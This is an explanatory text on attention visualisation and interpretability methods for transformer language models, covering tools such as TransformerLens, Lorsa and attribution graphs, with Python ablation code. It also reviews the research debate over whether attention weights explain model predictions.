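InTraVisTo's editing function replaces one word's part of a vector with another's. If $h$ is the vector, and $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two words' decoder vectors, scaled to length 1, then the edited vector is

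$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

For $h = (3, 1)$, $e_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and $e_{\text{new}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product of $h$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ is 3. The edit subtracts 3 in the old word's direction and adds 3 in the new word's direction, which gives $(0, 4)$.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they asked to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the last 3. The heat map showed an 8 in the output of the feed-forward network in the fourth-last layer, at the position where the model wrote a 3. They suspected that the model had found the right digit but failed to carry it to the output. The flow diagram gave this network 1.7% of the flow, while the other contributions at that layer were at least 1.8%. This small difference is weak evidence that the network had too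 little influence.

They then inserted an 8 before the wrong prediction. The model wrote the correct eight digits but added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that an edit at this point can change the answer and have side effects on later tokens. It does not confirm the diagnosis, because a strong push towards "8" near the top of the model would probably produce an 8 whatever caused the error. A fairer test would make the same edit at other layers, compare the results, and repeat this for many numbers.

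### Testing a head with TransformerLens and CircuitsVis

TransformerLens, the library that LM Transparency Tool uses to read a model's activity, also lets researchers change that activity. CircuitsVis draws the results. TransformerLens's official demonstration notebook installs both packages. With both, a user can capture an attention head's pattern, display it, remove or replace the head's activity, and measure the change in the output.

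The following example shows how to look for an induction head in GPT-2 small. The text is "Aunt Sally smiled. Later, Aunt", and a model that continues the repetition should prefer "Sally" to another name, such as "Mary". The measure of this preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores the model turns into probabilities.

```python
import torch
import circuitsvis as cv
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

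torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
text = model.to_tokens("Aunt Sally smiled. Later, Aunt")
sally = model.to_tokens(" Sally", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
mary = model.to_tokens(" Mary", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]

def preference(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, sally] - logits[0, -1, mary]).item()

# Capture and display the patterns of layer 5
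name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=[model.to_string(t) for t in text[0]],
    attention=cache[name][0])

# Remove head 5 and measure again
def remove_head(pattern, hook):
    pattern = pattern.clone()
    pattern[:, 5] = 0
    return pattern

ablated = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[(name, remove_head)])
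print(preference(logits), preference(ablated))
```

In a notebook, the picture appears when the display call is the last line of its cell. If head 5 is an induction head, its picture shows the final "Aunt" attending to "Sally". The function `remove_head` then ablates the whole head by setting all its attention weights to zero, which makes the head's result zero too.

Activation patching needs a second text, such as "Aunt Mary smiled. Later, Aunt". The user stores the head's output for this text and inserts it while the model reads the text about Sally. With invented numbers, the results might be:

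| Run | Logit of "Sally" minus logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Text about Sally | 4.0 |
| Text about Sally, head removed | 2.5 |
| Text about Sally, head's output from the text about Mary | 1.0 |
| Text about Mary | −4.0 |

With a difference of 4.0, the model gives "Sally" about 55 times the probability of "Mary", and with 2.5, about 12 times. Removing the head therefore greatly weakens the preference but does not reverse it. Patching lowers the difference by 3 of the 8 points that separate the two texts, so this head carries a substantial part of the information about the name, but not all of it.

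Replacing only the attention pattern would probably change very little, because the pattern is nearly the same in both texts. The final "Aunt" attends to the word after the first "Aunt" in each, but that word is a different name. Patching the pattern tests where the head gets its information, while patching the output also tests what information it moves.

To patch the output, the user must know where the library stores it. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) lists separate access points for the scores before the softmax, the attention pattern, the weighted sum of the values (`hook_z`) and each head's final contribution to the token's vector (`hook_result`). `hook_result` is off by default because it can quickly fill the GPU's memory.

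Researchers need to repeat a test like the one above with other names and remove other heads for comparison. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so they often use the head's average output over many texts instead. If removing a head hardly changes the preference, the head may still have been involved, because later heads can compensate for its absence.

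### Model coverage and installation

TransformerLens developers used to have to rebuild every type of model inside the library, so support for new models lagged. Version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's own code and adds access points to it. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the version released on 17 April 2026 supports 9,000 models and 48 architectures, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. At the time of version 2.0, the library supported about two dozen model families. By June 2026, the TransformerLens documentation listed more than 50.

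The command `pip install transformer_lens circuitsvis` installs both packages. Python 3.8 and 3.9 work only with version 2 of TransformerLens. Some models, including Llama and Gemma, require a Hugging Face access token. CircuitsVis's Python functions insert web-page drawing components into a notebook. By default, these components load from the internet, so the pictures may not appear without a connection. As of May 2026, the latest version of CircuitsVis was 1.43.3, according to Pkg Stats' *circuitsvis*.

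The new loading method uses eager attention because the access points need the attention weights, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* explains for the Apertus models. The memory limits for long texts therefore apply here too. Version 3.0 also launched without a built-in way to spread a model over several GPUs, which limited the size of the models users could study.

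Older tutorials load models with `HookedTransformer`, which still works in version 3 but Larson plans to remove in the next major version. It can give different internal numbers from the new loading method because it rearranges some parameters by default to make certain analyses easier. The new method leaves them unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens lists the value biases, which are constants added to the value vectors, among the parameters that this mode rearranges. In compatibility mode, removing a head leaves its constant part in place, while in the unchanged model the same code removes that part too. Researchers comparing ablations should therefore use the same setting throughout.

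Support for Mamba is experimental. One function derives a matrix from Mamba-2's layers that users can compare with attention patterns.

### Lorsa: replacing heads with smaller units

Ablation can show that a head matters, but not why it attended to a particular token. This is especially hard to work out if the head has several roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a trained replacement for each attention layer that has far more heads with narrower roles. A layer of the small model Pythia-160M has 12 heads, and its replacement has about 6,000, of which 64 are active for each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 heads replace 32, and 128 are active for each token.

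Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so a single number describes its output for a token. This number is the sum of the contributions from the tokens it attends to:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{i,j}\, v_j$$

$A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at token $j$, here a single number. The Lorsa dashboard displays the separate terms of this sum, which He and colleagues call the z pattern. They can give a different picture from the attention weights. With invented values for "cats chase mice", the row for "mice" might look like this:

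| Attended token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| chase | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| mice | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

"Cats" has the largest weight, but "chase" produces almost all of the output. BertViz and Inspectus would both highlight "cats".

For each Lorsa head, the dashboard shows the 16 strongest activations among 100 million tokens. It also lists the features that influence where the head attends, the features it reads and writes, and the original heads it resembles. One head in Pythia continues repeated phrases only if the next word is "you". For instance, it responds at a second "thank" if "thank you" appeared earlier. Its behaviour comes almost equally from two of the original heads, both induction heads.

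He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa's units are spread over several original heads. This seems to contradict Luger and colleagues, who knew of no confirmed case of a behaviour spread over heads that look meaningless individually. The "you" head isn't such a case, because each of the two original heads has a recognisable role by itself. The estimate also depends on how Lorsa happens to divide the layer.

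Lorsa heads can be narrowly specialised. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three of them attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. He et al. found such heads with path patching, which removes a head's output while blocking effects that pass through other attention heads.

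They also had a language model write descriptions of Lorsa heads and tested how well these predicted the heads' activity. Lorsa heads scored better than features from sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. They are therefore about as easy to describe as these features, which researchers already use, and have the advantage of showing which tokens the information came from.

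However, Lorsa only approximates the original layer, and the attention patterns it shows are the replacement's rather than the original's. Its heads also aren't fully independent. In Pythia, groups of 64 heads share the same queries and keys, so the 6,000 heads have only 96 different attention patterns for a text. Training a replacement takes 800 million tokens of text, and each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

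Users can try Lorsa without training one themselves, because Neuronpedia added it for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The website draws a graph of how features and Lorsa heads lead to a prediction. Selecting a Lorsa head shows its z pattern and the pairs of features that caused it to attend from one token to another.

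### Tracing attention through features

Anthropic's researchers kept the original heads and looked for the features behind their attention. They were already drawing attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features and the edges show how strongly one feature influences another, but they took the attention weights in these graphs as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph had an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

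Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add two things to the graph. One is QK attribution, which HeadVis later adopted. The other is the head loading, which measures how much of an edge passes through a particular head:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s)\, \alpha_h$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors. $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which head $h$ reads and writes information, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight between the two positions. If both features have a strength of 1, a head with a weight of 0.9 and a middle term of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. A head with a weight of 0.3 but a middle term of 2 has a loading of 0.6, so it matters more for this edge. The researchers use the loadings to choose which heads to examine,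 then use QK attribution to infer why those heads attended where they did.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" only in the chosen heads' attention calculation, so the information the heads could copy stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that the feature guides the heads' attention.

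They had to intervene in 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. A head may therefore matter even if removing it alone changes nothing.

The method also produced an unexpected explanation of how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend strongly when two words, such as "banana" and "yellow", fit together, and others when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear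 evidence of this.

The same heads respond to whether "18+5=23" is correct. The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first calculating the sum. Two kinds of question are too few to establish how general these heads are.

Like HeadVis, QK attribution does not by itself show when a token gets a large weight only because competing tokens score low, so the researchers have to look for such cases by hand. The features also don't capture all of the model's activity. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers could see that heads attended to an answer marked as correct, but they could not see how the model had recognised that 1945 was correct, because the features did not capture that step.

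### VISTA does not read attention weights

VISTA promises something much simpler. Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, present it as attention visualisation that works with any model. In fact, it uses neither attention weights nor anything else from the language model. It takes the words of a prompt, looks up a fixed vector for each in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors, and adds them up. It then removes one word at a time and calculates three scores:

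- how much the direction of the sum changes;
- how much its length changes;
- how the word's vector compares with the sum in each of its 50 entries.

Multiplying the three scores gives the word's importance. In the paper's example sentence, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the word "AI" has scores of 0.89, 0.76 and 15.67. Their product, 10.60, is the highest in the sentence.

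VISTA would give the same result for GPT-2, Llama or any closed model, because it never runs them. Word order doesn't affect its scores, since a sum is the same in any order, so each word would have the same importance in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Ahmed and colleagues add an optional statistical model that accounts for a word's position, but they train it to predict rankings from the original scores, so it contains no information about a language model's behaviour.

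The numbers in the example also can't come from the formulas. A direction score above 0.5 means that the remaining words point away from the original sum, so the removed word must contribute more than the whole length of the sum in that direction. Five of the seven words have such scores, so together they would contribute more than five times the total. The other two words couldn't cancel the excess because their contributions are also positive. The numbers are probably only illustrative.

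Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that fixed word vectors can't reflect context and that the method doesn't model interactions between words. VISTA may still be useful for quickly comparing the vocabulary of two prompts. To find out which words influence a closed model's answer, the user has to remove or replace words in the prompt and run it again.

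## Whether attention weights explain what a model does

Suppose BertViz shows a thick line from "mice" to "cats", and the model then writes "away". It is tempting to conclude that the model wrote "away" because of "cats". That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The head gives "cats" a large weight.
2. It therefore takes a lot of information from the position of "cats".
3. That information is about the word "cats".
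4. The information changed what the model wrote.

The picture shows only the weight. Each of the other claims can fail even if the ones above it are true.

### Large weights on short vectors

As the Lorsa example showed, a token with a large attention weight can contribute very little if its value is small. The same is true of an ordinary head, where the size of a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. If "cats", "chase" and "mice" have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1, they contribute 0.067, 0.48 and 0.09, so "cats" contributes the least despite having the largest weight.

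To find out how often this happens in a real model, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of what each token adds to a head's output:

$$\|\alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector of the attended token, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. They ran BERT on 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. In a typical head, the length of $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with the same weight could contribute vectors whose lengths differed thirteenfold.

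The vectors were also longer for rarer words, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). A picture of BERT's weights therefore tends to make common words such as "the" look more important than they are.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried both measures on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its cross-attention to match each English word with its German source. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure, since the average error rate across all layers was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with lengths.

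The choice of English word for each row also mattered. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in early layers attend to "ein", while heads in later layers attend to "Schüler". A line from "a" to "Schüler" can therefore be correct, because the head is already attending to the German for the next word.

Vector lengths can also mislead because they ignore direction. If two tokens contribute the vectors (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), both look important, but their sum is zero. ALTI, the method behind the LM Transparency Tool's scores, takes direction into account. Neither length nor ALTI shows what later layers do with the result.

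### Attention sinks

Attention weight and contribution differ most clearly for attention sinks. BERT gives large weights to full stops, commas and the markers that open a text or separate its parts, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little. For the separator marker, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to take shorter vectors from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

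This fits an earlier proposal that heads attend to the separator as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing. A head can put surplus attention on a token with a tiny value vector with little effect on its output. Earlier researchers had also found that changing the attention weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions.

Ohayon and colleagues instead attribute sinks to rank collapse, in which attention patterns in deeper layers tend to reduce to a few simple components, concentrating the weight on a few positions. They take this explanation from theoretical work and do not test it. The two accounts are compatible, because a head in which every token attends only to the first token has the simplest possible pattern, whatever caused it.

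If surplus attention weight causes sinks, as the no-op account holds, a head with another place to put that weight should stop using the first token. When MiniMax's developers tried a learnable sink, some heads stopped but others did not, so surplus weight is probably only part of the cause.

A sink can matter even though it adds almost nothing to a head's output. For example, a head might give 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.06 to a second and 0.04 to a third. If a program deletes the first token from the cache, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.60 and 0.40, which makes the head's output about ten times as large. This is probably why StreamingLLM, a method for processing continuous streams of text, keeps the sink tokens in the cache along with the most recent ones.

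A strong first column in an attention map is therefore poor evidence that the first token influenced the answer. If that token's value vectors are short, it is more likely that the head was mostly inactive on this text.

### Positions and words

Even if a head takes a lot of information from the position of "cats", that information may not be about cats, because earlier layers have mixed other words into the vector at that position. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) uses this to question whether even clear attention weights reveal anything about the input. Sparse attention gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, which makes a visualisation tidier, but a single remaining position can still contain information from the whole sentence.

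Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixture back to the input words, but it has the weaknesses described earlier. This mixing also underlies much of the best-known dispute about attention, which began with recurrent networks.

### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update a running summary. Their models read each text in both directions and produced one summary vector per word. A single attention layer then assigned each word a weight, and the weighted sum of the vectors went to a classifier. The ten datasets included film reviews, news articles and hospital records.

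They used "explanation" to mean that the words with large weights are responsible for the prediction. They argued that if attention explains a prediction in this sense, it should agree with other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out, which removes a word and measures how much the output changes. The rank correlations for the LSTMs were mostly around 0.5 or lower, according to Sriram in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a university course page on the debate. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher, probably because only the LSTM's word vectors contain information about the rest of the text.

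To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of each text. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. On a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap, many of these alternatives scored close to 0.69. However, in texts from patients with diabetes, which tend to contain a few telltale words, moving the attention often did change the prediction.

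Alternative weights are easy to find when several positions hold the same information. If three positions each contain the summary "this review is positive", with a score of 4, then the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) both give a weighted total of 4. The classifier receives the same number, although the two heat maps look very different.

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), ignoring the earlier layers and asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked how much the output changed and whether the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that rankings that combined a weight with its gradient predicted these flips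 better than weights alone. So attention weights are not the best guide to importance even in their own layer.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained model computes these weights from its other parts, so it might never produce the replacements. The search for replacements also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review in one dataset has 179 tokens whose weights can change, while the prediction is a single number. They add that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

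"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" reports four tests on LSTMs, one of which gave every word the same attention weight. This hardly changed performance on two news datasets, so the paper excluded them. If a model doesn't need attention for a task, being able to change its attention weights without changing its predictions doesn't show whether attention can explain what a model does.

Another test compared eight models trained from different random starting points. Attention was similar across the models for short film-review sentences, but it already varied a lot for patients without diabetes. Finding very different alternative weights for those patients is therefore less impressive.

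They also gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that sees each word by itself. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too. For the final test, they trained an adversary, a second LSTM that had to imitate the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. For each text, its training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

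where $\hat{y}$ stands for predictions and $\alpha$ for attention weights, with $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. TVD measures the difference between the predictions and KL the difference between the weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards different attention more strongly. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect score:

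| Dataset | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

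The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on the anaemia dataset.

However, the adversary is good evidence for Jain and Wallace's view. On full film reviews, one version's attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, yet it scored 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. A trained model can therefore attend to very different positions and work just as well. The adversary's LSTM had probably learned to store the important information at the positions it attended to, which would explain why its attention weights did not help a model that sees only single words. A heat map of the adversary would correctly show which positions it gets its information from, but would mislead anyone who assumes that the information comes from the words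 at those positions.

### What counts as an explanation

Much of the disagreement is about two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer, and an explanation can be one without the other. Jain and Wallace required faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that their results don't rule out attention as a plausible explanation, but warned researchers who look to attention for one true, faithful account. They did not test plausibility with human readers.

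A plausible but unfaithful picture can be worse than none for someone debugging a model, because they may stop looking too early. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out that people who use attention as explanation usually want to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and recommend saliency methods instead. Their advice is sound for that purpose but less useful for questions about a particular head.

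### From recurrent networks to transformers

The LSTM results apply only partly to transformers. An LSTM can work without attention because the network has already combined information across words. Making the attention weights equal lowered F1 by between 0.009 and 0.069 in the models above. A transformer has no other way to move information between tokens, so making all its attention weights equal would probably lower its performance far more.

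An LSTM of this kind also has one weight per word, applied just before the prediction. GPT-2 small has 144 weights for each permitted pair of tokens, most of them many steps away from the output. A researcher who found another pattern that works for one head would learn little about the whole model, because the other heads and the residual connection can preserve the prediction.

The mixing of information between tokens is at least as serious a problem in a transformer, because every layer mixes them again. When researchers repeated the comparison on transformers, attention again agreed poorly with other importance measures, but those measures also agreed poorly with one another. Poor agreement therefore can't show which method is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. Tests that change the model's attention and measure the effect don't rely on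 agreement between methods.

### Tests on newer models

Several recent experiments make such changes in large language models. Ohayon and colleagues developed a sparse attention method that skips blocks of tokens with low scores. They designed it for speed, but it also tests whether tokens with low scores contribute little. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly across 27 long-document tasks, and by about 1% when the model had to find a planted fact in a long text.

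This supports treating a large pale area in a heat map as unimportant to that head, at least on average. It does not show that the darkest cell is the most important, because the method keeps all the high-scoring blocks and never compares them with one another. A skipped token may also affect the answer through another head.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, ran a causal test before looking at attention patterns, the reverse of the usual order. The models were given a description of someone turning in a room and seeing an object after each turn. They had to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person had not faced that way before. People got every answer right, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, averaged 49%.

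Using path patching, the researchers found that a small share of the heads, in the middle and later layers, had most of the effect on the answer. After identifying these heads, they examined what each one attended to. Some attended to all the possible answers, others to the answer the model chose, and one seemed to favour "unknown". The model also had information about the viewpoint in its earlier layers, but apparently failed to connect that information with the right object. A visualisation of the heads that attend to all the possible answers could therefore look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong.

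Yang and colleagues then trained only the key heads, which improved the answers and took half the computing time of training the whole model. This result fits their account but doesn't confirm the labels they gave the heads, because training can improve a head whatever its previous role.

The "Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that attention can affect these models' answers, but Bogdan and colleagues' comparison suggests that how much attention a passage gets is a weak guide to how much it matters.

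### A hypothesis about gender bias, from picture to test

Vig's BertViz demonstration suggested that one head in GPT-2 small might be a source of gender bias, because "She" attended to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor". A year later, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such heads affect the model's predictions.

One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" refers to the nurse, "was caring" is a natural continuation. If it refers to the farmer, "was screaming" fits better. They measured the ratio

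$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}$$

and then changed "she" to "he". A model that ignores gender stereotypes would give about the same ratio for both. The total effect is the relative change in $y$.

To find out how much of this change passes through a head, they combined the text of one version with the head's attention weights from the other. With invented numbers:

| Pronoun in the text | Head's weights come from | $y$ | Relative change |
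|---|---|---|---|
| she | "she" | 0.50 | (starting point) |
| he | "he" | 0.70 | Total effect: 0.40 |
| he | "she" | 0.65 | Direct effect: 0.30 |
| she | "he" | 0.55 | Indirect effect: 0.10 |

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the head's attention weights, which in this example is a quarter. The test is especially good for checking a hypothesis based on an attention picture, because it changes the same weights that the picture shows.

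The prompts came from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. On Winobias, the average total effect was 0.25 for GPT-2 small and 1.05 for the largest GPT-2. It was only 0.07 for a version of GPT-2 small with random parameters, so the bias comes from training. However, these averages leave out all examples with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. With all examples included, the averages were 0.115 for GPT-2 small and 0.66 for the largest GPT-2.

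A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Changing the weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first 6 heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a few heads that increase it can match the total for all heads.

Head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had picked out by eye, was among the three heads with the largest indirect effects. It attends to the person who fits the stereotype. Of the other two, head 6 in layer 4 attends to the other person, and head 8 in layer 5 attends to the words just after the person who fits the stereotype. Someone looking for lines between pronouns and people could easily overlook head 8, although the model's representations of the words after "nurse" may well contain information about the nurse by that layer.

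Vig's guess was therefore supported for this kind of sentence, but it was incomplete because attention carried only part of the effect. The word "he" may also make "was caring" less likely, whoever "he" refers to. In a separate experiment with prompts such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues changed individual neurons and found the largest effects in the word vectors and the first layer. An attention picture can't show bias already in the vector for "nurse".

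Two other text generators, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed similar results. The results for BERT and its relatives were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations. All of these experiments measured the probabilities of prepared phrases, so they don't show how much these heads bias the text a model writes freely.

### What medical experts thought of highlighted words

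People who use a finished product see highlighted words and decide whether these help. They rarely choose an attention head or run an intervention. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied such users in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They were shown a type suggested by XLNet, a transformer the team had trained for the task, along with the model's confidence.

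Three versions of the interface displayed the attention weights of XLNet's last layer, averaged over its heads, as a darker background, darker text, or a bar under each word. A fourth showed plain text. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's displayed certainty were, from 1 (not helpful) to 5.

The experts scored the highlighted words poorly, with averages of about 3 at best. For systematic reviews, a coloured background averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Bars scored lowest for every type of article, although people can judge a bar's length more precisely than a colour's darkness. The certainty averaged above 4, whichever display the experts saw.

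The experts also rated their workload. Mental demand was lowest with a coloured background (37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text and 48.5 for bars), but plain text caused the least frustration. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 25 points for mental demand. The evidence is also weaker than the thousand articles might suggest, because the same five people gave all the ratings.

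This study measured perceived usefulness rather than faithfulness. Carvallo and colleagues did not test whether removing the highlighted words would change XLNet's answer, and they don't report whether the experts sorted articles more accurately with highlighting. XLNet had an average F1 score of 0.97, so its suggested type was nearly always right, and the experts may have had little need for an explanation.

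The low ratings therefore don't show that the attention weights were unfaithful. The word "randomised" may have determined the answer, but a doctor would notice it without any colour. High ratings wouldn't have shown that the weights were faithful either, since people can like highlighting that matches their own reasoning even if the model used something else. The study does show that the same weights can seem more or less helpful depending on how a tool draws them. It doesn't show whether a different head or layer would have been more useful, because the interface displayed only one average.

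### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for attention pictures is that they suggest what to test. Vig found one of the three heads with the largest indirect effects by comparing attention on two nearly identical prompts. A random choice would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. This is only one success, and nobody has counted how many promising pictures led to no finding, but there is also a mathematical reason to search this way.

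If a head has the same attention weights on both prompts, copying them from one to the other changes nothing, so their indirect effect is zero. A user can therefore rule out the weights of every head whose picture stays the same, though such a head may still move different information, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Heads whose pictures change are only candidates, because even a large change in the weights may have little effect if the value vectors are tiny or later layers don't use the information.

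Pictures can also suggest experiments that a researcher would not otherwise think of. A causal test covers only the question it was designed for, such as what happens if "she" becomes "he". For example, Luger and colleagues had no reason to test whether a head prefers foreign cities until they saw its puzzling link between "Knicks" and "Kidd". Anyone who finds a pattern in BertViz or Inspectus can test it on a small scale by writing down what the head should do on other texts before visualising them.

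Searching by eye favours heads with sharp lines and patterns that are easy to name. It can miss a head that spreads small weights over many useful tokens, or one that attends to the word after the important one. Running the causal test on every head, as Vig and colleagues did with the 144 in GPT-2 small, can also find these. That may take too much computing time when the model has thousands of heads and the prompt is long, so looking at a few pictures is a reasonable way to choose which heads to test first.
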